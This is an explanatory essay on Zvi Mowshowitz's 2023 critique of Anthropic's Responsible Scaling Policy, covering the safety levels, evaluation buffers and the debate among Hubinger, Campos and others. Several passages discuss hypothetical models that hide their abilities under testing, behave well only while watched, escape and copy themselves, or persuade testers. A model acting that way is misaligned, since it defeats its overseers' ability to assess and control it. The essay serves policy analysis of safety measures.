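# Zvi Mowshowitz on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

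## Anthropic's 2023 policy and how the argument about it began

A Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a public document in which an AI developer sets out which model abilities it can handle safely now, and when it would stop training or releasing models until its protections improve. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first RSP on 19 September 2023, promising to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. People worried about catastrophic risks from AI soon disagreed over whether such a promise constrains a company or mostly gives it a respectable reason to keep developing AI.

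Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* and cross-posts it to the forum LessWrong, joined that argument in October and December 2023. People took his reading seriously partly because *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (Mowshowitz, 2023) went through Anthropic's text clause by clause. He also had enough of a following that 80,000 Hours later interviewed him for more than two hours, partly about the three major labs' safety plans (*Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*).

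### ARC Evals' definition

The idea came from ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and renamed itself METR in late 2023. Its September 2023 page *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* defines an RSP as a policy that specifies how capable a model the developer can safely manage with its current protections, and the conditions under which further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improve. "Scaling" here includes better prompting, plugins and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as well as larger training runs.

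METR asked five things of a good RSP: limits, meaning observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe; the protections needed to contain the risk; evaluations that give early warning; a planned response, including readiness to pause; and accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its word. In one of its examples, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols for making a bioweapon. The developer would have to make sure that no user could get such help and that nobody could steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If it could not prevent misuse, it would have to keep everyone from using the model, including its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as best it could and build no more models of that kind until its security improved.

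ARC Evals hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the evaluations are accurate, development stops when danger appears and otherwise continues. ARC Evals stated this condition itself and conceded that the science of such tests was very new. It also said that in some scenarios a developer whose rivals were racing ahead might keep scaling after exhausting other ways of stopping them, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Siméon Campos, a critic of the policies, later called this kind of provision a "White Knight Clause".

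### The safety levels

Anthropic (2023) wrote its version "in the spirit of" this framework and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. It limited the policy to catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. It thought such an event could come either from people misusing a model or from a model acting autonomously and copying itself against its makers' intentions.

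The policy grades models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Each level requires two sets of safeguards. Containment measures address the risks of merely possessing a model, such as theft or escape, and determine whether Anthropic may start or continue training it. Deployment measures address the risks of letting people use it, including Anthropic's own staff.

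| Level | Abilities | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful in practice | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, detection of abuse |
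| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights, states unable to do so without significant expense; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Attack by expert testers on every form of access, automated detection of misuse, controls on internal use |
| ASL-4 | Left for later definition | Left for later definition | Left for later definition |

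Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, and thought there was a real risk that the next generation would reach ASL-3. A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the relevant abilities, or if someone could bring them out with further work costing less than 1% of what its training had cost. Under this second condition, training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not lower its level, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly undo that training within the 1% limit. Anthropic measured added risk against a baseline of search engines and textbooks that excluded other companies' language models, so it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's.

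The later argument centered on a commitment early in the document. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could scale faster than it could meet the safety requirements for the level concerned. Dangerous ability alone does not trigger the pause, so a company with its ASL-3 safeguards in place could train an ASL-3 model. Anthropic wrote that it aimed to enable the use of powerful models with precautions, not to prohibit them. It also kept an exception for extreme emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening the restrictions in consultation with governments.

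Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but it promised to define the level and its tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It admitted that this approach amounted to "building the airplane while flying it". It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, might survive and copy itself in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or might greatly speed up a malicious group's AI research. The missing definition mattered because Anthropic expected that protecting such a model would probably take new security research and several years of planning.

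### How the alarm worked

A developer that plans to stop before its models reach a dangerous level needs to know when they are close. Anthropic committed to running capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms). It also committed to testing every three months, because better tools and fine-tuning can make a model more capable without a new training run.

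For autonomy, the policy sets a numerical warning threshold, which a model reaches by passing at least half of the five placeholder tasks in the appendix. Each task would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The tasks include building a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent across undefended machines, planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source model, and adding a feature to existing software. The model gets ten tries at each task, with a computing budget of about $1,000 a try, and passes if it succeeds at least once.

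The main text describes this threshold as a "50% aggregate success rate", which makes it sound much higher than it was. A model that succeeds on one try in ten has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of failing all ten tries, so it passes the task about 65% of the time. With five tasks, a model must pass three to reach 50%. The figures below assume that each try is independent and that all five tasks are equally hard for the model.

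| Success rate per try | Chance of passing one task | Chance of setting off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

These figures are rough, because real tasks differ in difficulty and real failures tend to repeat, but they show how cautious the rule was. A model that fails nine times out of ten would more likely than not trigger it. Anthropic chose the rule because it reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved to succeed much more often without great difficulty.

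Anthropic had no such number for misuse. It was still working out with biosecurity experts which threats mattered, which abilities would worsen them and how to test for those abilities, and it acknowledged disagreement at each stage. So in September 2023, the half of the ASL-3 definition that dealt with biological weapons depended on tests Anthropic had not finished.

The other protection was the safety buffer, the margin between the point where a test first gives a warning and the point where the model would be dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a buffer of six times in effective compute, larger than the fourfold gap between tests. If a model would first trigger the warning at an effective compute of C, danger should begin at 6C. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just short of C, finds nothing, and does not test again until just short of 4C. The warning comes late, but effective compute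 could still grow by about 50% before the model became dangerous (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5).

That arithmetic depends on the buffer being sixfold. If an ability arrives in a jump and the true distance from alarm to danger is only threefold, the model becomes dangerous at 3C, after one clean test and before the next. The scheme works only if the real buffer is larger than the gap between tests, and a developer can estimate the buffer only by assuming that ability will keep growing as smoothly as it did in smaller models. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through measures such as a model's error in predicting text, but a developer can't tell from a steady fall in that error when a particular skill will appear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made much the same point that November, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. He said that the general trend is predictable, but that the arrival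 of specific skills, including dangerous ones, is very hard to predict.

Anthropic later conceded part of the difficulty in a review of the policy's first year, which it keeps on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. That may well have been right, but the buffer itself depended on the same assumption.

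### What had to happen next

Once an evaluation set off the alarm, the policy laid down these steps:

- If the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic had to activate them before it continued training.
- If they were not ready, it had to pause training and analyse whether the test had been too cautious or the model really was close to the next level.
- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write new evaluations, amend the policy through its formal process and resume.
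- If the model really was close, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level during training, Anthropic had to lock down the weights immediately. Its chief executive, its head of information security and others would then decide whether to delete them.
- If a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic had to stop deploying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that it would seldom need to withdraw a model altogether.

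Anthropic undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report each quarter to the board and to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust. No outsider had a veto, so Anthropic could rewrite the commitments through its own procedure. It has since done so several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July of that year.

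### September to December 2023

The dispute took shape within about eleven weeks of the policy's release on 19 September, and readers can follow most of it through LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), the forum's index of posts on the subject. On 14 October Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, published a defence called "RSPs are pauses done right". Campos (2023) attacked the framework on 25 October in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He expected it to do harm by default and wanted established risk management in its place. Mowshowitz first wrote about the subject the next day, in the 35th issue of his weekly AI round-up. ARC Evals revised its own page that day, after readers worried that it seemed to offer RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. In the new wording, the group said that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it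 did not intend RSPs to replace regulation, "now or in the future".

According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), leading developers released their safety policies on 27 October at the request of the technology secretary, ahead of the UK AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Amodei's remarks to the summit about Anthropic's policy appeared on LessWrong on 1 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the push for companies to publish such policies in *On the UK Summit* (2023) and promised a separate post on them for the following week. That post came out on 5 December.

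## Hubinger's case for the policies and Campos's case against

Evan Hubinger disclosed his interest in the first line of *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He worked at Anthropic, where he studied models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous flaw, and he had helped draft the company's policy. He addressed the post to people who shared his view that AI might cause an existential catastrophe and who were campaigning for a halt to development. He welcomed the campaign because it built public support for regulation, but he complained that the campaigners had no concrete policy for a government or a company to adopt.

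### A pause that comes with its own ending

The best-known call for a pause at the time was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which had asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hubinger thought that nobody really defended six months as the right length, and that a longer pause needs a condition for ending it. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has such a condition in mind, and should campaign for companies and governments to write it into an RSP. He said that anyone without such a condition wants a permanent stop, which he sympathised with but thought unrealistic for the time being. He expected that even a permanent stop would most likely come through RSPs whose thresholds no developer could meet.

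An RSP also supplies the trigger, because a developer may scale only as far as its evaluations allow. Hubinger was careful about what evaluations could show. He thought developers could already run capability evaluations reliably, given fine-tuning and careful engineering. What he called a safety evaluation tests whether a model would actually try to do the dangerous thing. Nobody knew how to do that reliably, partly because a model might behave well only while it expects people to be checking. He therefore wanted the final test to depend on understanding how the model works inside, and he laid out a path to it:

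1. Developers commit to stop scaling when their models reach particular abilities, and to resume only when they meet particular safety targets.
2. While models are weak, capability evaluations do most of the work, by showing that a model could not seize control from people. The remaining requirements mostly concern security and misuse.
3. Every policy admits openly that nobody yet knows what evidence would show a more capable model to be safe.
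4. Governments see the system in place at the companies and turn it into binding rules.
5. Before any model is capable of a takeover, researchers learn how to test whether they understand a model well enough to rule out deception. Governments make that test mandatory.
6. A developer whose model might be capable of a takeover passes the test or stops scaling.

The pause comes at the last step. A blocked company could resume scaling only by making progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to work out how it produces its behaviour, so it would have a strong reason to move people and money from scaling to this work.

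Hubinger wanted to start with companies for political reasons. He argued that companies give up future profits more readily than present ones, so they will accept strict conditions on models they have not yet built. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can accept the same conditions, since they expect the conditions never to apply. He also wrote that governments know what to do when 80% of an industry has committed to a safety standard and the other 20% is going ahead without it. Citing research on US presidents suggesting that each legislative success makes the next one easier, he rejected the idea that campaigners have a fixed amount of influence and should save it for the decisive moment.

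He called all this one story of how things could go well, and did not predict that it would happen by default. Step 5 requires a scientific breakthrough on schedule. When a critic objected to that assumption, Hubinger replied that every hopeful plan had to assume a solution to some unsolved problem. That is fair, but it means the policies would not produce safety on their own. Anthropic's policy also did not yet require a test of understanding.

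Readers also disputed the part he considered solved. Commenting on a copy of *RSPs are pauses done right*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger objected that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, such as prompting them to reason step by step, and that a model connected to other tools may do far more than it can alone. Hubinger conceded that he had probably put his claim too strongly. He still thought the problem was manageable because, he said, such techniques added little compared with scaling, and a developer could keep its strongest model mostly in-house. The first reason became less convincing from late 2024, when developers trained models to reason at length before answering and gained a great deal from it.

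Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute disputed the conclusion itself. A company that pauses until it believes its models are safe, he wrote, faces the same competitive pressure to resume that made it scale in the first place. He wanted developers to prove safety to an outside body before going further, with no presumption that they would ever succeed. Hubinger's sixth step is similar, but under his plan companies keep scaling in the years before they reach it, and Aguirre thought it might already be time for them to stop.

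Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, two other prominent supporters, published their views later in October, and each wanted more than RSPs. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) guessed that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut risk tenfold. When a commenter called that figure "wild", Christiano explained that he was imagining international regulation, since he did not think voluntary policies could replace it. He supported voluntary RSPs because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and would otherwise have had "significant reservations". Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. If it were up to him, the world would pause immediately and stop building more of the most advanced AI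 chips. But he feared that campaigning for this would produce a partial pause, such as a ban on large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, followed by a faster and more dangerous race. He called RSPs a "robustly good compromise" because people who thought the danger remote could still agree in advance on conditions for stopping.

### What Campos found missing

Siméon Campos had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and ten months helping to write standards for AI. He agreed that companies should have to meet stated requirements before continuing, and should measure their models' abilities rigorously. But he argued that other industries already did both as part of a fuller procedure that the designers of RSPs had ignored.

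That procedure requires a company to show that the risk it creates is below an acceptable level, so not knowing the risk counts as a failure. Engineers can quantify the chance of a reactor accident because they understand reactors and many of the ways they fail. Developers understand large language models far less well, which Campos saw as a reason for more caution. He described six standard steps and compared RSPs with them.

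| Step | What a company should do | What Campos found in RSPs |
|---|---|---|
| Set risk levels | State how likely and how severe a harm it will accept | No such statement; lists of dangerous abilities in its place |
| Identify risks | Search systematically for everything that could go wrong | No systematic search; nothing on how abilities might combine |
| Assess risks | Estimate the likelihood and severity of each | Words such as "unlikely" and "speculative", without numbers |
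| Treat risks | Reduce each risk until it is within the accepted level | Many useful safeguards, but no level to show that they are enough |
| Monitor | Check that the estimates still hold | Capability evaluations, which he thought belonged here |
| Report | Inform the people exposed to the risk | Anthropic's reports after release, when people had already borne much of the risk |

Campos was most concerned that the policy did not specify a level of risk. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive in the real world by itself. He pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lower figure. He also argued that nobody could hold the company to such a vague word, since if an "unlikely" disaster happened, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly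 or been unlucky.

He made the same objection to ARC Evals' example of a dangerous ability, a model that would let most people with a life sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as effectively as specialists with doctorates. He asked why the threshold was most graduates, since a model that did this for only one in ten might still be intolerable. He argued that the choice of ability is arbitrary unless the developer first writes down the maximum risk it will accept, say a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity, and works backwards from that to the ability it needs to watch for.

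Campos used nuclear accidents to criticize how developers search for risks. The engineers at Chernobyl had not thought their accident possible, and at Fukushima many things went wrong at once. A developer that tests only for dangers it has already thought of will miss accidents like these. Hubinger took nearly the opposite view, expecting most dangerous abilities to rise together. Developers could then measure any of them, and could choose the ones that policymakers found most alarming. That might hold for a model that nobody has tried to adjust to pass the tests, but a company that needs to pass a particular test has a reason to suppress the ability it measures and leave the others alone.

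To show how large the unstated risks might be, Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several answered above 1%, and the highest answer was 5%. He compared this with the US nuclear regulator's requirement that reactor designs keep the yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000. A 1% yearly risk is a hundred times that limit, for a far worse event. At a constant rate, it adds up to about 10% over a decade, and a 5% yearly risk adds up to about 40%. These answers are weak evidence, since Campos chose the people himself and did not report how many he asked. Hubinger thought that a model barely over the ASL-3 line posed little risk if Anthropic kept it in-house. But such wide disagreement about the risk at ASL-3 supports Campos's view that somebody should have assessed it before Anthropic chose the safeguards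 for that level.

### The White Knight Clause

Campos's third main objection was to ARC Evals' exception for a developer whose rivals are racing ahead. As he read it, the exception allows a company that considers itself good to build a dangerous system because bad companies would otherwise build one first. He thought this "kills commitments", because every developer considers itself good. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would each argue that safety research needs a responsible company at the frontier. Meta and Mistral, which release their models' weights, would argue that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. If they all adopted the exception, each could cite the others' progress as its reason to continue, and the policies would fail to restrain the race.

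Campos granted that having to inform the board, the employees and the authorities was a minimal form of accountability, but he doubted that it would deter anyone. A company would need to play the white knight only if the state were failing to act, he argued, and such a state would probably not act on the warning either. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the provision, limited to extreme emergencies, and he objected to ARC Evals offering the stronger version to everyone else. In his view, no company had the right to decide for society that a higher risk of catastrophe was acceptable.

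In the clause's defence, a company that expects to break its promise in an emergency is more honest if it says so in advance. Even Akash Wasil, a critic of RSPs whom Campos thanked for his feedback, thought Anthropic was right to do so. But the clause means outsiders can rely on the promise only as far as they trust the company to recognise an emergency.

### Campos's remedies

Campos expected RSPs to do harm by default, mostly through their effect on governments. He thought the phrase "responsible scaling" would lead policymakers to conclude that scaling could continue responsibly before anyone had run a test. He wrote that if the risk was really 1%, the honest name would be "catastrophic scaling". He did not believe that companies would strengthen weak first versions within a few years, because he knew of no industry that had done so; aviation took decades and many crashes. He expected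 companies to lobby for a weak version, and officials to accept it because it seemed to remove the conflict between safety and progress.

Rather than simply abandon the work, he proposed these changes:

- Developers should rename the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments".
- Each document should open by stating that a company made these commitments alone and in the middle of a race, that it cannot show them to be sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as public policy.
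- It should also point to a separate document describing the measures that would be sufficient, which regulation should require.
- Developers should promise to follow those stricter measures if all other large developers did the same, with reliable enforcement and government permission under competition law.
- An independent body should choose a panel of forecasters and experts in risk management and AI. The panel would estimate, among other things, the yearly chance that particular states steal an ASL-3 model and the chance of a catastrophic accident before the ASL-4 tests give a warning. It would publish its methods and, where that was safe, its results.

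Campos would have based the underlying framework on existing standards, such as the ISO/IEC guidance on risk management for AI. He admitted that experts from other industries considered those standards very weak and that adapting them to general-purpose AI would take a great deal of work. He showed convincingly that RSPs left out steps that other industries consider basic. It is less clear whether anyone could have carried out those steps well for a language model in 2023, and a company forced to state a number might have made up a comfortable one. Campos answered that nuclear engineers had also begun with rare and poorly understood accidents, and had learned to estimate them by trying.

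### Where the two sides met

Hubinger found the post "very frustrating". He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, and thought Campos had spent nearly all his effort proving a point that nobody disputed. He thought the real disagreement was whether adopting RSPs now would make stronger regulation easier or harder later. Campos had addressed that question only in a short passage, arguing that there would be too little time to revise weak rules before the danger grew. Hubinger expected many more chances to legislate because AI was becoming more important to the economy. Wasil thought political attention was scarcer than that. He thought the British government was looking for something substantial to show the public before its summit, and might accept a mild measure from companies and move on.

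Hubinger was right that much depended on this, but his reply did not address the missing risk levels. A government that copied a policy with no stated level of acceptable risk would copy that omission too, even if it had many chances to fix it later.

Campos also challenged Karnofsky for calling RSPs a "compromise". He wrote that they might be a compromise with people less worried about AI than Karnofsky, but that they offered nothing to people who were more worried. Karnofsky replied that he had meant a compromise with people who wanted less caution, because agreement with them was the most likely route to progress. He also defended treating the policies as first drafts, because individual companies often revise their rules faster than whole industries do.

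Wasil's main charge was that the advocates were defending two different things. The idea they described was an RSP with named tests, scores that would stop development and evidence that the safeguards would work. The existing RSP had few of these, and for the most dangerous models it promised to work something out later. He feared that policymakers would take praise for the idea as praise for the existing policy. The advocates' early wording gave him some grounds for this. *ARC Evals: Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. METR now claims only that good RSPs, widely adopted, would reduce the risk significantly compared with "business as usual".

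Wasil had listed stronger measures he wished RSP advocates would endorse, including a moratorium, a worldwide cap on computing power and a licensing regime. Hubinger replied that he definitely agreed with these, but that good RSPs were the most effective way he knew to bring about a pause, and he wanted public pressure to improve existing RSPs. Another commenter added that Anthropic had left gaps in its policy because nobody yet knew how to fill them. Wasil accepted that, but thought it was a reason to tell governments plainly that nobody could write an adequate RSP, instead of recommending RSPs to them.

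The sharpest exchange was under Karnofsky's post. Wasil wrote that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to continue. Hubinger answered that the conditions "are very clear", quoted the pause commitment, the ASL-3 definition and the required safeguards, and called Wasil's comment lazy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed with Wasil. He said the rules on release did not affect whether Anthropic would stop training, and the rest was mostly a list of security measures that did not depend on how the model behaved and that Anthropic could put in place whenever it liked. He could not imagine Anthropic wanting to scale and being unable to.

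Hubinger held that the order of events still mattered, because Anthropic would have to wait if a model approached ASL-3 before the security was ready. He conceded that this was "a relatively weak commitment in terms of a scaling pause", and that a lot depended on the missing definition of ASL-4. He would also have accepted the criticism that Anthropic had not yet detailed any conditions for stopping training other than security.

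By then they agreed on most of the facts. Hubinger was right that Anthropic had stated a condition for pausing, and Habryka was right that the company could always meet it with enough money and effort. Such a condition can delay a company and make it pay for security earlier than it otherwise would, but it cannot stop a company for years, as a test of the model itself might if nobody knew how to pass it. Hubinger's whole case depended on that kind of test, which Anthropic had postponed to ASL-4. The thread ended with one participant opening a prediction market on whether the security commitments would ever cause a pause.

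Habryka discussed the policies further with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka and Greenblatt (2023) agreed that "Conditional Pause Commitments" would be a better name, since it would oblige a company to state when it would stop and when it would resume. Habryka worried that even then, companies under enormous commercial pressure would find ways to pass any safety test required before the next model. Greenblatt described Anthropic's policy as an IOU on the most important questions, and thought that was probably acceptable. He estimated a 60% chance, roughly, that Anthropic would work out its ASL-4 tests and safeguards within two years if no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka roughly agreed with the estimate but was troubled by the other 40%, in which case Anthropic would have used a promise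 it never kept to win the support of many leaders in AI safety and relief from much of their criticism.

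## What Zvi concluded in 2023

Mowshowitz's first verdict, in the 35th issue of his weekly round-up, was that RSPs would help, but that the versions companies had written so far would not make scaling responsible by themselves. He thought these policies could lay the groundwork for stronger ones, or could become "safetywashing", with companies using the language of safety to justify scaling as fast and as dangerously as before.

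Mowshowitz called the existing policies, at best, IOUs for thinking about what a responsible policy would contain. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, had pointed out that Anthropic had already done a little of that thinking. Mowshowitz accepted this, but wrote: "Debts acknowledged are better than debts unacknowledged, but they remain unpaid." In early November he told readers he had not yet analysed Anthropic's policy closely enough, and he put the subject off until he could. He returned to it in a December post, which gave Anthropic more credit than the October one and was much more specific about what was missing.

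### A policy for releasing models

In December Mowshowitz refused to call the documents "responsible scaling policies". He called them "responsible deployment policies" instead, because no company had shown him anything close to a responsible rule about which models it would train. In his view Anthropic came closest, with the beginnings of a reasonable plan for releasing a model, provided it was safe to create and test the model. He would also have accepted "Conditional Pause Commitments", the name that Habryka and Greenblatt preferred.

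Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model only if world-class experts spent "many dozens of hours" on each subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed. The company could not be sure of passing this test, however much it spent, but it could meet the conditions for training whenever it chose, as Habryka had pointed out. Mowshowitz therefore saw "good hard commitments to deployment pauses with teeth" but nothing comparable for training. He thought that was adequate for the models of 2023, which were dangerous only if released, but expected it to become inadequate as models improved.

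He also listed what Anthropic had done well, and stressed that much of it was expensive. The security commitments impressed him most. Anthropic had promised only that states could not steal an ASL-3 model "without significant expense", and he preferred this admission to a claim it could not support, that the model would be safe from a country such as Russia or North Korea. He called the promise to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause a big step, and saw signs that Anthropic was already acting on it. He also praised the decision to judge a model by its underlying ability, regardless of what it had learned to refuse.

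His deeper objection was that the policy treated scaling as the default. It never required Anthropic to explain why it needed a more dangerous model. Mowshowitz quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted developers to promise not to scale unless they really needed to, and to state in advance what would count as needing to. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to adopt part of this at ASL-4 and above, where it would have to justify taking the risk as well as take precautions against it.

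### What happens when the alarm goes off

Mowshowitz distrusted the fourfold gap between tests and the sixfold safety buffer because both assume that ability grows smoothly. He thought this assumption far too strong even for a model that hides nothing, and Anthropic warned that a misaligned ASL-4 model might conceal its abilities under some kinds of testing. He also doubted the buffer's assumption that outsiders who get hold of a model will improve only a little on Anthropic's methods of getting the most out of it.

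The response procedure let Anthropic decide that an alarm had been too cautious, write new tests and resume training, which Mowshowitz called a "takesies-backsies" clause. He feared that companies would find it too tempting, especially a less careful company that had copied Anthropic's rules. But he also worried that if nobody could cancel a false alarm, people would design tests that never go off. Elsewhere in the post he suggested a rule that would help with both problems: a company could tighten its policy by itself but would need outside oversight to loosen it, in general or in a single case. Anthropic used the same procedure for tightening and loosening.

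If a model had already passed the next level during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Mowshowitz was "very happy" with that response, though he would have made deletion automatic at ASL-4, before shareholders, a government or the model itself could prevent it. He was much less happy with Anthropic's plan to revise the policy afterwards, for example by testing more often. Anthropic had suggested elsewhere that higher levels might call for a test at every doubling of effective compute. Mowshowitz argued that the buffer is meant to make such an overshoot impossible, so if one happens, the company has misunderstood how ability grows and cannot fix the problem by adjusting the numbers. He thought it should at least treat every later model as one level more dangerous than its tests indicate, and ideally stop scaling until it knows exactly what went wrong.

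Mowshowitz objected most strongly to the rule for a model already on sale that turns out to be more capable than its tests had shown. Under the rule, Anthropic would keep serving existing customers while it looked for serious risks. Mowshowitz would shut the model down first, give customers the previous one, and discuss the problem afterwards. The interruption might last only hours. Anthropic reasoned that its safety buffer would make withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. But if the earlier tests had failed to bring out the model's abilities, nobody would know how much of the buffer remained. Mowshowitz had the better argument, and his remedy would disrupt Anthropic far less than the pause in training it had already promised to be able to afford.

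### Danger before release

The policy deals mainly with the danger that someone steals the model or misuses it after release. Mowshowitz thought this was the right focus at ASL-2, no longer trusted it at ASL-3, and assumed it was wrong at ASL-4. Testers read a lot of a model's output and can then act in the world, so a sufficiently persuasive model could do harm through them during Anthropic's safety testing. He also thought it likely that at least one person inside Anthropic would want a model to escape. By ASL-4 he would worry about training itself, in case the model found a physical way to affect the world that nobody had anticipated.

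Zvi gave too little credit to one of Anthropic's safeguards. At ASL-3, Anthropic promised to log all internal use, including testing and use in training, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". This addresses part of his complaint, but it would not catch a tester who read something persuasive and acted on it at home, and it depends on the monitors recognising dangerous actions.

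He also wanted developers to keep their security at least one step further ahead than Anthropic's policy required, because a company that aims to secure its weights only just in time may be slightly too late.

ASL-4 was the largest part of the policy that Anthropic had promised to fill in later. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had at least guessed at a definition, but he wanted a firm upper limit straight away, or a list of signs that staff might have reached that level. He thought people could stop a self-copying model of the kind Anthropic described only for a very short time, because it would soon learn to recruit human helpers, and that the next level might follow in less than a year. He also wanted persuasion added to the abilities that trigger ASL-4.

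Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had given no indication of what would make a model too dangerous to train even if the company secured it and kept it in-house. This was slightly unfair, because Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4 called for an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe on their own. Such a requirement could stop a company for years. But Anthropic presented the sketch as speculation that would probably differ greatly from the final version, so in 2023 it had committed only to writing a definition of ASL-4.

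### Reading the policy without trust

Much of this assumes that a company will use every loophole it has. Mowshowitz said so openly: "I am evaluating the RSP as if I do not trust you." He reasoned that other companies might adopt the same rules, that the people applying them would be under great pressure, and that whoever had the final say would probably be untrustworthy. A policy that works only for a trustworthy company may still help, but it isn't safe for other companies to adopt or for legislators to copy into law.

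Anthropic should have expected readers to ask how the least scrupulous company in the industry would use its policy, because it had offered the policy as a model for others. In its September announcement, it said it hoped the policy would be "useful inspiration" to policymakers and other companies. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission for the UK summit, it wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

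The standard is harsher when used to judge Anthropic itself. The company described the policy as its current best guess and an early iteration. In a young science some of the tests will be wrong, and a company acting in good faith needs room to correct them. Mowshowitz admitted that any wording would still require trust. When some critics worried that companies would learn to satisfy safety tests without becoming safer, he replied that the same could happen under regulation. Besides making the tests as robust as possible, the only solution he saw was to give authority to people who really want to prevent a catastrophe. His standard is a good way to find loopholes, but every policy will fail it to some degree.

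### Between Campos and Karnofsky

Mowshowitz agreed with Campos that Anthropic should have written down how likely and how severe a harm it would accept. He expressed likelihood in "nines," where a safeguard that holds 99% of the time has two nines and one that holds 99.9% of the time has three. Anthropic had called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to survive in the real world or to get past even simple security. Mowshowitz wanted three nines for each step, and at least two.

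The numbers matter because a model has to both beat the security and survive outside to escape and spread without help. With two nines (99% confidence) that it would fail at each, the chance of it doing both would be 1 in 10,000 if the two were independent. They probably are not, because a model that turned out to be good enough at hacking to beat the security would probably also be better than expected at surviving outside. In the worst case, the chance is close to 1 in 100. A reader cannot tell from "unlikely" which of these Anthropic meant, or whether it meant something worse. Even Christiano, who liked much of the policy, put the chance that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at only "well over 90%", or at least one nine, in comments that Mowshowitz quoted.

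Mowshowitz also rejected the White Knight Clause, including Anthropic's limited version. He allowed that in an extreme enough situation a company might be right to race ahead unsafely, but he thought it should have to break its own policy to do so, admit this and accept the consequences. If the policy includes an exception, a company can abandon its safeguards and still claim to be following the policy, instead of having to defend the decision as a breach. He was not entirely consistent, though, because when he described what it would mean to scale only out of need, the first need he suggested was that another developer had got substantially ahead.

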